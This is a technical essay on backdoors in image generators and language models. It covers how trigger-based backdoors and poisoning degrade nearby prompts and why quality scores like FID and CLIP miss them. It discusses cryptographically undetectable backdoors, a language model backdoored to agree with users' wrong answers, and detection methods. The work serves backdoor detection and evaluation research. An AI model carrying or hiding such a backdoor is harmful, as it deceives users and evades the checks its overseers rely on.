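A text encoder turns a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and prompts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) introduced the kind of backdoor in this example, which alters only the encoder. The attacker trains the encoder to give triggered prompts embeddings that match the attacker's target, while keeping the clean encoder's embeddings for ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts come from a large collection of captions, and probably few of them mention any one style, so the training may do little to preserve the embeddings of ordinary prompts near the target.

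Chen and Zhu describe the side effect as a local deformation. Let Δf(x) be the backdoored embedding of prompt x minus the clean one, and let x₀ be the target. For a nearby prompt x₀ + δ,

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + Jδ,

where the matrix J describes how quickly the change varies around the target. Training can leave the target itself almost where it was, so that Δf(x₀) is small, and still move its neighbours a long way if J is large. In Chen and Zhu's measurements, the change varied more steeply around black-and-white prompts than around unrelated ones, and mostly along a few directions. They suggest that styles are more fragile than objects because many different prompts share a style, while prompts about one object form a compact cluster. The explanation is plausible, but their tests of this attack compare only two styles with one object.

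### 120 related prompts and 120 controls

For the black-and-white backdoor, Chen and Zhu combined 20 subjects, such as "a woman" and "a bridge", with six descriptions of the style, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". The 120 control prompts paired neutral descriptions, such as "studio photo", with general subjects. No prompt in either group contained the trigger. For each prompt, the clean and backdoored models generated images from the same random seed.

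Chen and Zhu used two measures. The semantic drift score compares the two encoders' embeddings of a prompt:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x)).

It is zero when the embeddings point in the same direction. The CLIP difference compares the pictures:

Δs(x) = s(x, I_backdoored) − s(x, I_clean),

where I is the picture and s is its CLIP similarity to the prompt, calculated with a separate clean copy of CLIP. A negative value means that the backdoored model's picture matches the prompt less well.

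The average drift score was 9.43 times as high on related prompts as on controls for the black-and-white backdoor, 3.17 times for one that blurred images, and 1.50 times for one that produced dogs. An embedding can move without the picture getting worse, so the CLIP differences are better evidence of damage. For the black-and-white backdoor, CLIP similarity fell by as much as 0.10 on related prompts and barely changed on controls. Chen and Zhu compared the two groups' averages with Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, and got t = −3.61 and p < 0.001.

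A loss of 0.10 is large. In *BlackMirror* (2026), which tests backdoor detectors, one trigger that visibly changed the picture lowered the similarity from 0.2920 to 0.1979. But 0.10 is the far end of Chen and Zhu's results, and they do not give the average loss. The t value allows a rough estimate. With one pair of pictures for each of 120 prompts per group, the gap between the group averages is

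3.61 × √(2/120) ≈ 0.47

standard deviations. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.03, the related prompts would have lost about 0.014 more than the controls on average. An average loss of 0.10 would require a standard deviation of about 0.21, which is implausible for scores that start near 0.30. The backdoor probably did serious damage to some black-and-white prompts and little to many others.

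The p-value is also less reliable than it looks, because the test treats the 120 prompts as independent. They reuse 20 subjects, and two of the six descriptions differ only in hyphenation ("black and white photo" and "black-and-white photo"). Averaging the six differences for each subject and running a paired test on the 20 subjects would account for the repetition.

The baseline is also incomplete. Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on harmless captions and found little change, but they tested it only on general prompts. Outputs for black-and-white prompts might get worse after any fine-tuning. Testing the harmlessly fine-tuned encoder on the same 120 prompts would show whether harmless fine-tuning also degrades them.

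### The dog backdoor

For the backdoor that produced dogs, the related prompts named puppies, huskies and other dogs. Their average CLIP difference was not significantly different from the controls' (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu nevertheless argue, based on the lower quantiles, that the average hides severe failures among the worst-affected prompts. The 5% quantile, for example, is the value that the worst 5% of prompts fall below.

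| Quantile | Related prompts | Controls | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0185 | −0.0126 | −0.0059 |
| 5% | −0.0261 | −0.0229 | −0.0032 |
| 1% | −0.0415 | −0.0423 | +0.0008 |

The gap shrinks towards the extreme and disappears at the 1% quantile, where severe failures should be easiest to see. But with 120 prompts, that quantile depends on the one or two worst results, so it is weak evidence either way.

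The gap at the 10% quantile could easily be chance. With 120 results, that quantile is roughly the 12th-worst, and its 95% interval runs from about the sixth-worst to the 18th-worst. For the controls, the sixth-worst result is close to the 5% quantile, −0.0229, so the related prompts' −0.0185 is well inside the interval. The controls may also have included the target, because one of the study's 20 general subjects is "a dog". If Chen and Zhu kept it for this test, 5% of the controls were dog prompts.

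The table therefore neither supports the claim of severe failures nor rules them out. CLIP similarity is a poor test for this kind of damage. *BlackMirror* reports a fall of only 0.016, from 0.3206 to 0.3046, for a backdoor that turns dogs into cats. A clean prompt for a puppy could produce the wrong animal, and the image could still score within the controls' usual range. Counting dogs with an image classifier would be a more sensitive test.

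### Other kinds of attack

Chen and Zhu also tested a black-and-white backdoor made with Textual Inversion, the method Huang and colleagues used to attach a backdoor to a new word. The CLIP differences for related prompts and controls largely overlapped and stayed close to zero, with a few negative outliers. Chen and Zhu interpreted the outliers as sparse damage. But Textual Inversion leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so the outliers may instead come from small numerical differences between runs. In that case, they show how noisy the measurement is.

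Most of the evidence for damage to nearby prompts comes from attacks that change a text encoder's weights. Chen and Zhu name this as a limitation, since backdoors in the network that generates the image may behave differently. However, they found a similar shift on cat prompts after training a diffusion model on 100 mislabelled pet pictures.

### Two dilution calculations

An overall average weights each group of prompts by its share of the test set. If 1% of prompts lose 0.10 in CLIP similarity and the rest do not change, the average changes by

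0.01 × (−0.10) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.001.

This is a loss of 0.1 on the scale that multiplies CLIP scores by 100. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured 26.44 for a clean model and 26.92 for one with a Rickrolling backdoor, a gain about five times as large as that loss. FID was also close, at 24.49 for the clean model and 24.81 for the backdoored one. These scores came from 5,000 general MS-COCO captions, and the backdoor may have had a different target from the one Chen and Zhu studied.

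Adding more general prompts doesn't solve the problem. If 100 of 10,000 paired prompts lost 0.10 each, and the differences on the rest had a standard deviation of about 0.02, the 90% interval for the average change would be roughly −0.0014 to −0.0006. The loss would be statistically significant, but it would also pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.005. The interval is correct for the average but doesn't show that the loss is concentrated in 100 prompts.

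A small test may contain no affected prompts. If 1% of captions were close to the target, about 60% of random samples of 50 captions would include none of them.

FID can dilute the damage much more. Suppose that pictures have a single feature, and that both the real pictures and the clean model's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Fréchet distance between them is 0. If a backdoor moves a random 1% of the outputs by three units, the mean becomes 0.03 and the variance becomes

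1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 3² = 1.0891,

which gives a standard deviation of 1.0436. The distance is then

0.03² + 0.0436² ≈ 0.003.

If all the outputs moved by three units, the distance would be 3² = 9. Moving only 1% of them that far produces about 1/3,000 of that distance, because the formula squares the changes in both the mean and the standard deviation.

This example starts from a perfect clean model. Suppose instead that the clean model's mean is 0.5, which makes its distance 0.25. Moving 1% of its outputs three units further from the real mean raises the distance by about 0.033. Moving them three units in the opposite direction lowers it by about 0.027. A backdoor could therefore damage a small group of pictures while slightly improving the FID.

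FID responds when damage affects a large share of the images. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, removed two of CIFAR-10's ten classes from one set of pictures, and a test based on FID detected the loss in 93% of trials with 200 pictures in each set. But Chen also optimised 512 images of visual noise to match only the feature mean and covariance of real photographs, and the noise had a better FID (24.7) than a fresh set of real photographs (58.6).

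### Dilution in a poisoned model

*Nightshade* (2023) measured the same effect across 2,000 concepts. The attack poisons a generator so that prompts for one concept, such as a dog, produce another, such as a cat. It has no separate trigger. Prompts for the poisoned concept act as the trigger, and prompts for neighbouring concepts are the clean inputs. The table gives average failure rates for Stable Diffusion XL with 200 poisoned examples. A failure is a picture that a CLIP classifier assigns to the wrong concept.

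| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 96% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 94% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 79% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 36% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% |
| All concepts, weighted by number | 2,000 | 6.6% |

The five nearest concepts are almost unusable, but the overall failure rate is only 6.6%. The clean models in *Nightshade* had failure rates of up to 8% on the concepts used to test the attack, so 6.6% would not look unusual.

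Overall scores do worsen when an attacker poisons many concepts. With 100 concepts poisoned, the model's CLIP similarity fell from 0.33 to 0.27 and its FID rose from 15.0 to 28.5. With 500, both scores were close to those of random noise.

### Choosing prompts and reporting quantiles

To find this damage, a test has to include enough prompts that the backdoor is likely to affect. If 1% of ordinary prompts are close to the target, 120 prompts close to the target provide as many relevant cases as 12,000 general ones. General prompts are still necessary because they show how the model performs in ordinary use and can reveal damage unrelated to the target.

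Prompts close to the trigger need to be measured separately. Chen, Jiang and colleagues studied a backdoor whose trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts missing only the scene activated the backdoor 17.8% of the time and prompts missing only the action 14.5% of the time, while unrelated prompts never activated it. The backdoored model's overall FID was 23.83, slightly better than the clean model's 24.49.

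| Prompt group | Example for a black-and-white target | What the group can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| General | Captions sampled from ordinary use | Widespread damage |
| Target-related | "A grayscale photo of a horse" | Damage near the attacker's target |
| Matched controls | "A studio photo of a horse" | Changes that also affect unrelated prompts |
| Trigger-related | "A photo of 5 horses", if the trigger is "6" | Accidental activation |

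Research on removing concepts from image generators gives some guidance on which prompts count as related. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, with every erasure method tested, erasing "cup" cut accuracy on "wine glass" from over 90% to under 50%. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) groups vulnerable concepts by type, including objects that look alike, similar art styles, words usually paired together, and members of a larger category. Embedding similarity alone is not enough to identify related prompts. When *Nightshade* poisoned "fantasy art", prompts naming the fantasy artist Michael Whelan also failed, although such related phrases can be far apart in embedding space.

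Control prompts should be as difficult for the clean model as the related prompts are. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing a concept mainly affected related ones, but "bell cote" and "oboe" got worse whichever concept was erased. The original model drew these two correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others. If such easily damaged concepts appeared only among the related prompts, a tester could wrongly conclude that they got worse because they were close to the target.

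For each group, the tester can report the average signed difference, the 10% and 5% quantiles, and the number of prompts. The extra loss near the target is the related prompts' average minus the controls' average. Estimating the 1% quantile takes more prompts. Even with 1,000, its 95% interval runs from about the fourth-worst result to the 16th-worst. *Age-related delay in information accrual for faces*, a study of brain activity, shows one way to compare whole distributions, which is to take the difference between two groups at each of nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and correct the intervals for the nine comparisons.

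The tester should also generate images for each prompt from several seeds. If a backdoor had no effect and the CLIP difference varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, 5% of single pairs would show a loss of at least 0.033. Averaging ten seeds per prompt would reduce that threshold to about 0.010, so prompts with consistent damage would stand out. Averaging can hide a failure that occurs with only one seed in ten, so the tester should count clear failures too, which for a black-and-white target means counting the pictures that contain colour.

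FID depends on sample size, so it is a poor choice for small groups. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), FID was 12.3% higher with 150 images than with 600, and 25.1% higher with 60. Paired differences avoid this problem because every prompt has its own clean picture to compare against.

### Testing without knowing the target

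Researchers who build a backdoor know which prompts are close to its target, but a defender usually doesn't. Testing 2,000 topics with 120 prompts each would take 480,000 pictures from the two models, before any controls or repeated seeds. A t value as large as Chen and Zhu's has a probability of about 0.0004 if there is no real difference, so testing 2,000 harmless topics would produce nearly one false alarm on average. The defender would therefore have to retest the worst topics with new prompts and seeds.

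A shorter first round would save work but could miss a damaged topic. Suppose the defender tries ten prompts per topic and retests the worst tenth of topics. If a damaged topic had an average loss of 0.014 and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.03, that topic would reach the second round only about 58% of the time.

The drift score takes less work for a first round because it doesn't require any pictures, but it needs a clean copy of the encoder and cannot detect changes elsewhere in the model. The search also covers only the topics on the defender's list, so a list of common objects and art styles could miss a backdoor whose target was one company's logo.

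## Whether quality scores can reveal or rule out a backdoor

Suppose someone modifies a clean image generator so that it draws the attacker's logo whenever the prompt contains a certain string of characters, and otherwise runs as before. For any prompt without that string, the original and modified generators draw the same picture from the same seed. Any score calculated from those pictures, such as FID, CLIP score or a human rating, is therefore the same for both generators. A better metric, a better baseline or a larger sample of clean prompts wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

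Let M be the clean model, M′ the backdoored one and T the set of triggered prompts. If M′(y, ε) = M(y, ε) for all noise ε and every prompt y outside T, then any score S that uses only prompts outside T gives S(M′) = S(M). This holds whatever M′ outputs on T, whether a harmless logo or dangerous medical advice. If the two models' clean outputs are not identical but follow the same distribution, the scores can differ only by sampling noise.

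*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" A backdoor made the model agree with the user's wrong guess whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. For one phrase, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% and clean accuracy was 88%. Editing the weights reduced the ASR to zero but left clean accuracy at 88%, so clean accuracy did not indicate whether the backdoor worked.

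### The chance of including the trigger

A tester who doesn't know the trigger might include it by accident. If each prompt independently has a chance q of containing it, the chance that at least one of n prompts does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, the chance that a test of 10,000 prompts includes at least one trigger is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. The other 99% of such tests would contain only clean prompts.

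| Chance per prompt | Expected triggered prompts in 10,000 | Chance of at least one | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 3 million |

Testers may not notice the backdoor even if the test includes the trigger. In the first row, the ten or so triggered outputs would hardly change an average over 10,000, so the tester would have to inspect individual outputs.

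The value of q depends on the trigger and on who writes the prompts. An everyday word such as "burger" will appear in many ordinary test sets. One of Khilar's triggers, "Quartz ledger:", consists of four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so a random four-token string has about a 1 in 6 × 10¹⁸ chance of matching it. People don't write prompts at random, but they seldom type that phrase. Adding more prompts from the same source may not help, because even a million photo captions might not contain the trigger.

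### When clean performance survives poisoning

Most attackers don't add a neat rule to a finished model. They train on altered data, which can also change clean outputs, particularly near the attacker's target. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, worked out when this damage stays small. They began with a classifier that has two labels. The attacker adds a fixed trigger to a share ρ of the training inputs and gives them all the same label. Under some conditions on the data, the loss function and the size of the trigger, the model's expected error on clean inputs satisfies

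R_clean ≤ R_mix / (1 − ρ) + K × [h / (1 − ρ)]^α.

R_mix is the expected error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and usually shrinks as the training set grows. K and α are constants that depend on the loss function. The overlap term, h, is the share of ordinary inputs that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class average, measured in the trigger's direction. If ordinary inputs are normally distributed in that direction with a standard deviation of 1, h is about 4.6% for a trigger of length 8 and 0.006% for length 16. When h is close to zero, only the first term matters. Its factor, 1 / (1 − ρ), is 1.05 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 1.52 at 34%.

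Wang and colleagues also derived a lower bound on clean error. If triggered inputs fall among ordinary ones, some clean error remains however much training data there is, because the model has learned conflicting answers for similar inputs. The triggers most likely to appear in a test set by accident are therefore also the most likely to harm clean performance, while a rare trigger can stay out of the test set and do no such harm.

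The analysis extends to generative models in one case, when ordinary inputs don't vary at all in some direction. An attack whose trigger lies in that direction will succeed. A trigger word that ordinary prompts never contain is roughly equivalent. The result assumes that the attacker changes only the training data and uses a fixed trigger, and that the model can learn the mix of clean and poisoned data about as well as clean data alone.

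"Succeed" here requires only that the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs be no larger than a constant multiple of the clean model's error as the training set grows. A poisoned model with twice the clean model's error could still meet this definition, so the theorem doesn't predict identical quality scores.

Wang and colleagues tested this case on a diffusion model that draws handwritten digits from class labels. They used an extra label, 10, as the trigger for a 7 with a square patch. The mean squared error was below 0.01 for both triggered and ordinary outputs. An unused label fits the theorem's assumption, but written prompts rarely do. Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary outputs with training pictures, not with a clean model's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the backdoor reduced quality.

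### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a backdoor can escape detection even if the tester chooses each input based on the model's earlier answers instead of sampling at random. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a sample of applications, but the company may have kept a secret way to get any application approved.

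A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one by submitting inputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart even with access to the complete model, including its weights. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
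|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: they are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| The complete model | Classifiers trained on random Fourier features, a simple network with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
| The complete model | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data is hard |

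The first result relies on digital signatures. The backdoored classifier departs from the original only when the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can feasibly forge without the secret key. For anyone without the key, q is effectively zero however they choose their inputs, and accuracy on ordinary data is unaffected. The construction doesn't hide the signature check from someone who examines the model's internals. The backdoors in the two white-box results stay hidden even then, but those results cover only simple networks.

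All three results concern classifiers, not generative models. The signature argument doesn't seem to depend on the output being a label, so it may extend to a generator, but Goldwasser and colleagues don't prove this.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can convey the trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. If training can teach a model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. However, the defender needs examples marked as triggered or untriggered, which a set of clean outputs doesn't provide. Kaneko's claims also cover only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

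### Lower scores without a backdoor

Low quality scores might reveal a backdoor even if good scores can't rule one out. A low score is evidence of a backdoor only if backdoored models get low scores more often than clean ones do. Clean models can score low too, because harmless fine-tuning, compression and poor training data can all lower quality.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 downloadable models have a backdoor, and a test flags 30% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones for low quality. The test flags 30 backdoored models and 990 clean ones, so only about 3% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If it flagged clean models as often as backdoored ones, a flag would provide no evidence. Low quality can even suggest that the wrong model has a backdoor. In BadGraph, the repaired model's novelty and diversity were further from the clean scores than the backdoored model's were.

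A tester can estimate the false-alarm rate only by testing many clean models, including fine-tuned and compressed ones. Khilar's detector, which examines weights, initially flagged two of six clean models. After an adjustment for the overall size of each model's weight changes, it flagged none. Six models are too few to establish a low rate, since a detector that flags 39% of clean models would flag none in a sample of six about one time in 20.

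*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more thorough calibration for a related problem. A company that sells access to a language model may secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one, but honest companies also run the same model with different settings. The researchers set their threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations per test condition, then tried it on 26 honest services, none of which had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. Two earlier tests, calibrated in the same way, never detected a company that replaced 10% of its answers, even with 200 requests.

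### Testing whether two models are the same

One of those earlier tests comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. It ignores quality and asks whether two language models' answers follow the same distribution. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both models and counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. The distance between the models is

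(average match within model 1) + (average match within model 2) − 2 × (average match between models).

Suppose two answers from the same model match at 30% of positions on average, and two answers from different models match at 26%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.08. Identical distributions would give zero on average, so the tester checks whether 0.08 is larger than chance would produce.

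With 20 to 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then applied the test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. They also fine-tuned a model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia passages. The test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the code.

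A two-sample test can therefore detect additional training even when the test prompts are unrelated to that training and quality hasn't changed. Gao and colleagues found pairs of models with similar accuracy on programming problems but very different answers, often because both models failed nearly every problem in different ways. If a backdoored model is presented as an exact copy of a trusted one, the test could detect the substitution without using the trigger.

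*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of check about 30 times cheaper. The method looks for prompts for which a model's first token varies between runs even at the lowest randomness setting. For these prompts, two tokens are almost tied for most likely, so a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model outputs.

These tests detect a change but not its cause. A model can fail because of a backdoor, but also because of fine-tuning, compression or a different system prompt. A model described by its publisher as a fine-tune should differ from the original, so a failed test doesn't indicate whether it has a backdoor.

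A model that passes the test may still have a backdoor. The comparison covers only the prompts in the test, and if each prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, 25 prompts have a 0.0025% chance of including it. Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't raise that chance. The test can also miss real differences, because two different distributions can have the same pattern of matches.

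A change that affects only some of the tested answers becomes much harder to detect as their share falls. In one of *API-TAIL*'s settings with 200 requests, the chance of detection was 73% when a cheaper model wrote 25% of the answers, 33% when it wrote 10%, and 9% when it wrote 5%.

### Triggered outputs that score well

Even a tester who happens to include the trigger may see a normal quality score. *BlackMirror* (March 2026) compared clean and triggered outputs of Stable Diffusion 1.5 by their CLIP similarity to the prompts.

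| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Clean | Triggered | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | Fixed image | 0.2920 | 0.1979 | −0.0941 |
| PaaS | Dog becomes cat | 0.3158 | 0.2129 | −0.1029 |
| Rickrolling | Dog becomes cat | 0.3183 | 0.2506 | −0.0677 |
| EvilEdit | Dog becomes cat | 0.3167 | 0.2768 | −0.0399 |
| BadT2I | Dog becomes cat | 0.3206 | 0.3046 | −0.0160 |
| BadT2I | Black-and-white picture | 0.3206 | 0.3190 | −0.0016 |
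| BadT2I | Added patch | 0.3206 | 0.3203 | −0.0003 |

Similarity to the prompt falls sharply when a backdoor replaces the whole picture with a fixed image, but hardly changes when it adds a patch and leaves everything the user asked for in place. The four object-swap attacks have the same goal, yet they lower similarity by amounts ranging from 0.016 to 0.103. This may be partly because some attacks fail more often than others. BadT2I had the lowest ASR of the four in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues. If its average here includes pictures that still show the dog, that average understates the effect of a successful swap.

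Text metrics have the same weakness. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) describes a summarisation model whose trigger makes summaries more positive. With "Twitter" as the trigger, the sentiment score rose from 0.40 to 0.69, but ROUGE-1 fell only from 41.7 to 39.3. Part of that fall came from replacing a random word in the text with the trigger, which lowered a clean model's score by 0.6 points.

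### What detectors examine

The detector in *BlackMirror* checks the details of a picture against the prompt instead of checking their overall similarity. One AI model lists the objects and style in the prompt, another lists what appears in the picture, and the detector compares the lists. It then removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt, generates new pictures and checks whether the mismatch persists. A persistent mismatch, such as a cat that keeps replacing the requested dog, suggests a backdoor, while an ordinary error, such as a stray tree, usually disappears. Without this second step, the detector wrongly flagged 93% of clean outputs.

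With both steps, it caught 95.4% of triggered outputs and wrongly flagged 15.1% of clean ones, averaged over eight attack settings. Its F1 score, which combines the share of triggered outputs caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 89.5 out of 100. With a second set of targets, the F1 score was 88.5 and the false-alarm rate 11.0%. The paper's text gives false-alarm rates below 5% for two of the object swaps, but its table lists 14.3% and 10.3%.

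Half the test prompts contained a trigger, far more than in ordinary use. If only one prompt in 1,000 contained one, the same error rates would produce about 158 false alarms for every triggered output caught. The detector also can't find a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. It checks only for changed objects, patches and styles, and depends on a second AI model to describe pictures accurately. For one fixed-image attack, the older detector UFID did better, with an F1 score of 90.9 against 80.0, because UFID checks for nearly identical outputs.

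Other detectors don't rely on the trigger turning up by chance. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes some that try to reconstruct the trigger and others that learn to recognise backdoored models from their weights or answers. Khilar's method compares a model's weight changes with those of clean fine-tunes and ranks every token in the vocabulary. It ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but Khilar found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

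*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. This works because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the trusted model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. One backdoor in the paper responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered it, the difference was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, but on similar prompts that didn't trigger it, the difference was only 3.7 standard deviations above that average. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may have only prompts that don't set off the backdoor.
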